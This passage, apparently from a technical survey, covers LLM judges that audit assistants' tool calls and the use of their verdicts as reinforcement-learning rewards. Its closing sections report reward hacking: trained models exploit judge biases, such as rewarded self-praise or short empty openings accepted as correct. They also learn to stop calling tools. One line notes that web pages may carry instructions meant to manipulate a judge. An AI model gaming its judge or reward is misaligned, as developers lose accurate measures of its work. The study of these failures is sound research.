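Checks written in code are less useful for telling strong models apart. In MCP-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 matched the tools' specifications in more than 99% of their calls, but the judge gave them only 0.65 and 0.59 out of 1 for handling dependencies.

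### Letting several judges vote

Combining several judges by vote helps if they make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges, and it reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of their families.

A vote would have made a large difference to InternVL3.5-14B. For a call to win two of three votes in ATP-Bench, the Claude or the Gemini judge has to pass it. Together they passed at most 6.83% + 11.46%, or 18.3% of the calls, so the model's Success Rate under a majority vote could not exceed that. Averaging the three Success Rates would give 28.9%, because the GPT-5 judge's lenient verdicts would still count. (This treats each Success Rate as a plain share of the same calls.)

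A majority of judges can still be wrong, and the choice of judges affects the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted every model family equally. A developer comparing Claude and Gemini models would benefit from including judges from neither family.

Disagreement between judges is useful. When Pombal and colleagues dropped the criteria on which judges disagreed most, self-preference fell. Necessity could be one of the most disputed criteria in ATP-Bench, but it is too important to drop. The developer could instead have people review the calls on which the judges disagree.

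### Changing the prompt

The order of the criteria in a prompt can affect a judge's marks. Wang, Chang and colleagues therefore shuffle the criteria into five different orders, have the judge mark each task once with each order, and average the scores. To test this, they had three OpenAI models mark 50 tasks with and without the procedure. For each task, they calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the three models' scores ÷ their average

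The average coefficient improved slightly, falling from 16.8% to 15.1%. It measures how closely different judges agree, not how steady one judge is from run to run. Agreement with people improved more, from 1.24 to 1.43 out of 2. Because the researchers introduced shuffling and averaging together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Changing the prompt or the judge made a bigger difference. Agreement with people was 1.43 with explicit scoring criteria in the prompt and 1.09 without them. Replacing the judge, o4-mini, with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini lowered agreement to 0.95, while the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4 raised it only to 1.48. A developer with a limited budget should probably write clear criteria and choose a capable judge before paying for five runs of each audit.

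For the Precision Inspector, that could mean defining a "minor" omission in the parameters or adding an example of a purely decorative picture. Splitting the prompt into six questions is less promising, because Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when each prompt contained one criterion than when it contained all of them.

### Judges that look for evidence

None of these remedies gives the judge information that its prompt lacks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence before deciding, for instance by searching the web, running code or inspecting part of an image. Such a judge could open photograph IMG#1-2 to see whether it shows the crossing strands, or run the search for Lake Suwa and Itomori and find that it returns a film poster.

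So far, judges that gather evidence have shown no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. You and colleagues compared five of them with three ordinary judges trained to reason before deciding. On RM-Bench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers, one evidence-gathering judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary judge 73.9%, but the other four evidence-gathering judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the best ordinary judge was slightly ahead, at 67.7% to 66.7%. You and colleagues note that these tests only partly measure a judge's ability to find missing evidence. Gathering evidence might help more in an audit of picture searches.

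The extra steps also take time and money and introduce new mistakes. The judge might check the wrong claim or misread a result, and a web page it opens could contain instructions meant to manipulate it. In ATP-Bench, running the searches would also make the scores depend on the search engine, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. Looking up a photograph in the user's own documents avoids that dependence and would cover many of the calls, since models rely so heavily on the reference tool.

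## Using the verdicts to train the assistant

A developer can also use a judge's verdicts to train an assistant with reinforcement learning, by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each call judged needless.

A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

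Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model solves a maths problem correctly in all eight attempts but makes a pointless web search in four of them. If only the answer counts, all eight attempts get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so training does not discourage the searches. If each search lowers the reward by 0.5, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the attempts with a search have an advantage of −1 and the others have +1.

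### Searching because of an irrelevant cue

Yang and colleagues used such a penalty to remove a bad habit they had deliberately created. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which call for Python. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to every factual question. The cue was a label resembling an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between two markers.

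They then tested the model, with and without the cue, on maths problems from DeepMath, which was also the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, which is easier.

| Cue | Test | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue | Increase in points | Increase after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 39.2 | 0.0 |
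| "REFERENCE" | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| "REFERENCE" | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 0.3 |

The model had learned to search when it saw the cue, even on problems where a search was no help.

When Yang and colleagues instead attached programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems, the cues had little effect, and the model did not start running Python on factual questions. During training, the model's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Yang and colleagues therefore think a model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning matters too, because programming cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most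 3.5 points.

The habit also depended on how reliably the cue predicted a search. With the answer markers, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all training questions with the cue needed a search, 11.7 points when 80% did, and zero when 70% did. The increase was 2.1 points at 50%, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

### Subtracting half a point for each unnecessary call

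To break the habit, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano judge each call by the strict test of whether a competent model could answer without the tool. The reward for an attempt was

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

where the subtraction applies whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose an agent answers the question about £1,000 in savings correctly, after searching the web for the compound interest formula and running a Python program. Under the strict test, both calls are unnecessary, so the reward is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as for a wrong answer without any calls. With only the Python call it would be 0.5, and with no calls 1. If another question really needs a search, an agent that searches once and answers correctly also gets 1, because a necessary call neither costs nor earns anything.

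After training with this reward, the cue raised searches by at most 0.3 points. On problems containing the cue, accuracy was higher with the penalty than without it in all six comparisons, including 92.8% versus 83.0% for the web-index label on GSM8K. Accuracy also generally matched or exceeded that of a model trained without cues, although it was lower for the web-index label on DeepMath (55.2% versus 59.0%).

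Each run lasted only 30 training steps and used a single seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary if it were repeated. The cues were artificial and, in the main runs, appeared with every factual question, whereas ordinary training data would contain weaker patterns. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 Nano may be biased, but they report no comparison of its verdicts with human labels.

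They also report the penalty's results only for maths problems. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have had the same low search rates, so these results can't rule out that the agent also stopped searching for facts it didn't know.

Whether the penalty discourages useful calls depends on the judge's mistakes. Under this reward, a call is worth making only if

increase in the chance of a correct answer > 0.5 × chance that the judge calls it unnecessary

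If a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 70%, the expected reward rises by 0.4. A judge that wrongly flags one in five such searches imposes an average penalty of 0.1, so searching is still worthwhile. A judge that always flags them imposes a penalty of 0.5, and the agent does better by guessing. This could happen if the judge knows much more than the agent. Before training, a developer should therefore have people identify some calls that the agent needs and check how many the judge flags.

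### Rewarding well-placed pictures

In *LLM-I*, Guo and colleagues used the judge's marks to train models that write illustrated answers. They created about 4,000 requests and labelled each one to set an exact number of pictures for the answer, require at least one, forbid them or leave the number open. The model had to work out the number from the request.

The reward has three parts. One is a fixed rule about the number of pictures. When a request calls for an exact number,

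R_rule = pictures made ÷ pictures required, if there are not too many

R_rule = 1 − 0.3 × number of extra pictures, but never below 0, if there are too many

For a bread recipe that should have four pictures, three would earn 0.75 and six would earn 0.4.

The other two parts are the scores from the text judge and the picture judge, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. R_llm comes from the text judge, Qwen3-235B, which scores the writing as well as the placement and content of the tags. R_mllm comes from the picture judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scores the finished pictures.

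The formula for the combined reward appears to contain a misprint. With the paper's weights, it reads

R = 0.2 × R_rule + 0.5 × R_llm + 0.3 × R_rule

so the picture judge would have no effect. But Guo and colleagues describe R_rule as a gate that multiplies the picture judge's mark, which suggests that they meant

R = 0.2 × R_rule + 0.5 × R_llm + 0.3 × R_rule × R_mllm

If the recipe has three of its four pictures and the judges give 0.8 for the text and tags and 0.7 for the pictures, the reward is 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.16, or about 0.71. With no pictures, the rule and the picture judge add nothing, and the reward can't exceed 0.5.

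To see what each part contributed, Guo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one part removed at a time and tested each version on OpenING, a separate benchmark of illustrated answers.

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.24 |
| Full reward | 8.18 |
| Without the text and tag judge | 7.85 |
| Without the picture judge | 7.76 |
| Without the rule | 4.76 |

Without the rule, the model learned to leave pictures out, and it scored lower than before training. The two judges could not prevent this. Guo and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in preliminary tests of GPT-4o as a judge. It sometimes gave good marks to an answer that described a picture in words instead of showing one.

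Removing the text and tag judge lowered the score by only 0.33, perhaps because the two judges partly assess the same qualities. Removing it also removed the mark for writing, so the test does not isolate the value of judging the tags.

The average mark for tags rose from 2.9 to 4.6 for this model and from 1.5 to 3.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images. However, Guo and colleagues used the same measures for this test as for training, so the models may partly have learned to produce what that judge marks highly. Human ratings on a new set of 30 tasks are better evidence. They rose from 19.3 to 61.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 62.3 to 72.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model, which received only the text-based tasks.

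### Models that stop calling tools

Other studies confirm that training a model on verdicts about its calls may lead it to make fewer of them. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, had DeepSeek-R1 mark each search as useful only if it advanced the task and had sensible inputs. They trained a small model to predict these marks and used its predictions as a reward for every call. When they added this reward to GRPO in the usual way, the model being trained learned to make fewer calls rather than better ones. The predictions are never negative, but GRPO subtracts an average, so a call with a low predicted mark still counts against the attempt.

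Ma and colleagues solved this by comparing each call only with calls made at the same turn in other attempts. They also gave the calls a weight of 0.01, against 1 for the final answer. With these changes, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions rose from 46.90% to 48.62%.

Tool use can collapse late in training. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained models of three sizes with an existing method that rewards correct answers reached in few tool calls. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, fell to 0.01 calls per attempt, but only after step 300. The two smaller models did not collapse. Yang and colleagues trained for only 30 steps, which may have been too few to reveal a collapse.

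*CARE-PO* makes it less profitable to skip calls by also charging the agent for evidence it fails to find:

cost = calls made ÷ call budget for the task + share of the required evidence not found

Repeated calls count twice. With a budget of four, an agent that finds everything in two calls has a cost of 0.5. An agent that makes no calls has a cost of 1, the same as one that finds everything in four. Ye and colleagues set each budget before training so that it doesn't shrink as the model makes fewer calls. They also add a known successful attempt to each group for comparison. None of their models stopped calling tools, but a 9-billion-parameter model dropped some calls after training, and an LLM judge classed 21% of those as necessary.

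Models can also stop using tools even when there is no penalty for using them. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to use tools on videos, the average number of calls fell from 2.5 to zero within seven steps. Adding a penalty for skipping tools kept the models calling them.

Rewarding tool calls can cause the opposite problem. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding every tool call, useful or not, led to many redundant calls. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that research agents may search and then reason without using the search results, because their training rewards calling a tool. Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving no bonus even for necessary calls.

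Another option is to replace the judge's guess about necessity with evidence. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, forbid tools in at least two of every sixteen attempts and reduce the penalty on questions the model often gets wrong. For a correct attempt,

reward = d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)

where d is the share of attempts that failed, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. With one extra call, the reward is about 0.53 if a quarter of the attempts failed and 0.92 if seven-eighths did. Compared with ordinary GRPO, three models made 18% to 25% fewer calls, and their average scores were 7% to 10% higher. This method needs questions with checkable answers, so it would not transfer easily to deciding whether a recipe needs a picture.

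### Models that learn to please the judge

Training can also push a model to exploit the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the biased reward kept rising while the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. On a test of medical answers, a model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after the same training with it.

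These biases were deliberate, but ordinary judges have exploitable flaws too. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model in training ended up writing only short, empty openings, which the judge accepted as correct answers.

Yang and colleagues' penalty leaves little room for this kind of exploitation. If the agent persuades the judge to approve a useless search, it only avoids losing half a point, which it could also do by not searching. The agent also can't sway the judge with a long justification elsewhere in the response, because the judge doesn't see it. But the judge, GPT-5 Nano, also decides whether the final answer matches the correct one, and fooling it there would earn a full point.

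In *LLM-I*, by contrast, the text and tag judge's mark is worth up to half the reward, so a model can gain by writing whatever that judge marks highly. The picture rule limits this only partly, because the text and tag mark counts whether or not the rule is met. A tag that sounds useful but leads to a poor picture could still earn a good mark from the text and tag judge, although the picture judge should give a low one.

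High overall accuracy does not make a judge safe to train against. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. In most runs, they had first taught the model to give certain kinds of worthless answer occasionally. It learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs, always on hard problems. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest value of

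exposure = how often the model gives such an answer × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

The judge's error rate alone was enough to identify the flaw in only six of these runs. A developer could make the same calculation for tool calls that earn a reward. If 10% of attempts contain a needless search and the judge approves 5% of those searches, the exposure is 0.005. If 1% contain a decorative picture and the judge approves 30% of those pictures, the exposure is 0.003. The searches are the more urgent problem, even though the judge catches a larger share of them.

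Developers can also limit how far the model drifts from its original behaviour during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the scores a small judge gave rose sharply during training, while the model's real accuracy peaked early. A penalty for drifting reduced the problem. Yang and colleagues trained without this penalty, so an independent check of their judge is more important.

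*AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents, randomly varies the judge's prompt so that a model can't adapt to one wording. It can also cap the judge's score at 0.2 when an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved. But *AgentTune* mainly uses its LLM judge for testing, because judging every training attempt takes a lot of time for a small benefit. Even Yang and colleagues' short runs involved 15,360 attempts each (64 questions, eight attempts per question and 30 steps), and every tool call needed its own verdict.
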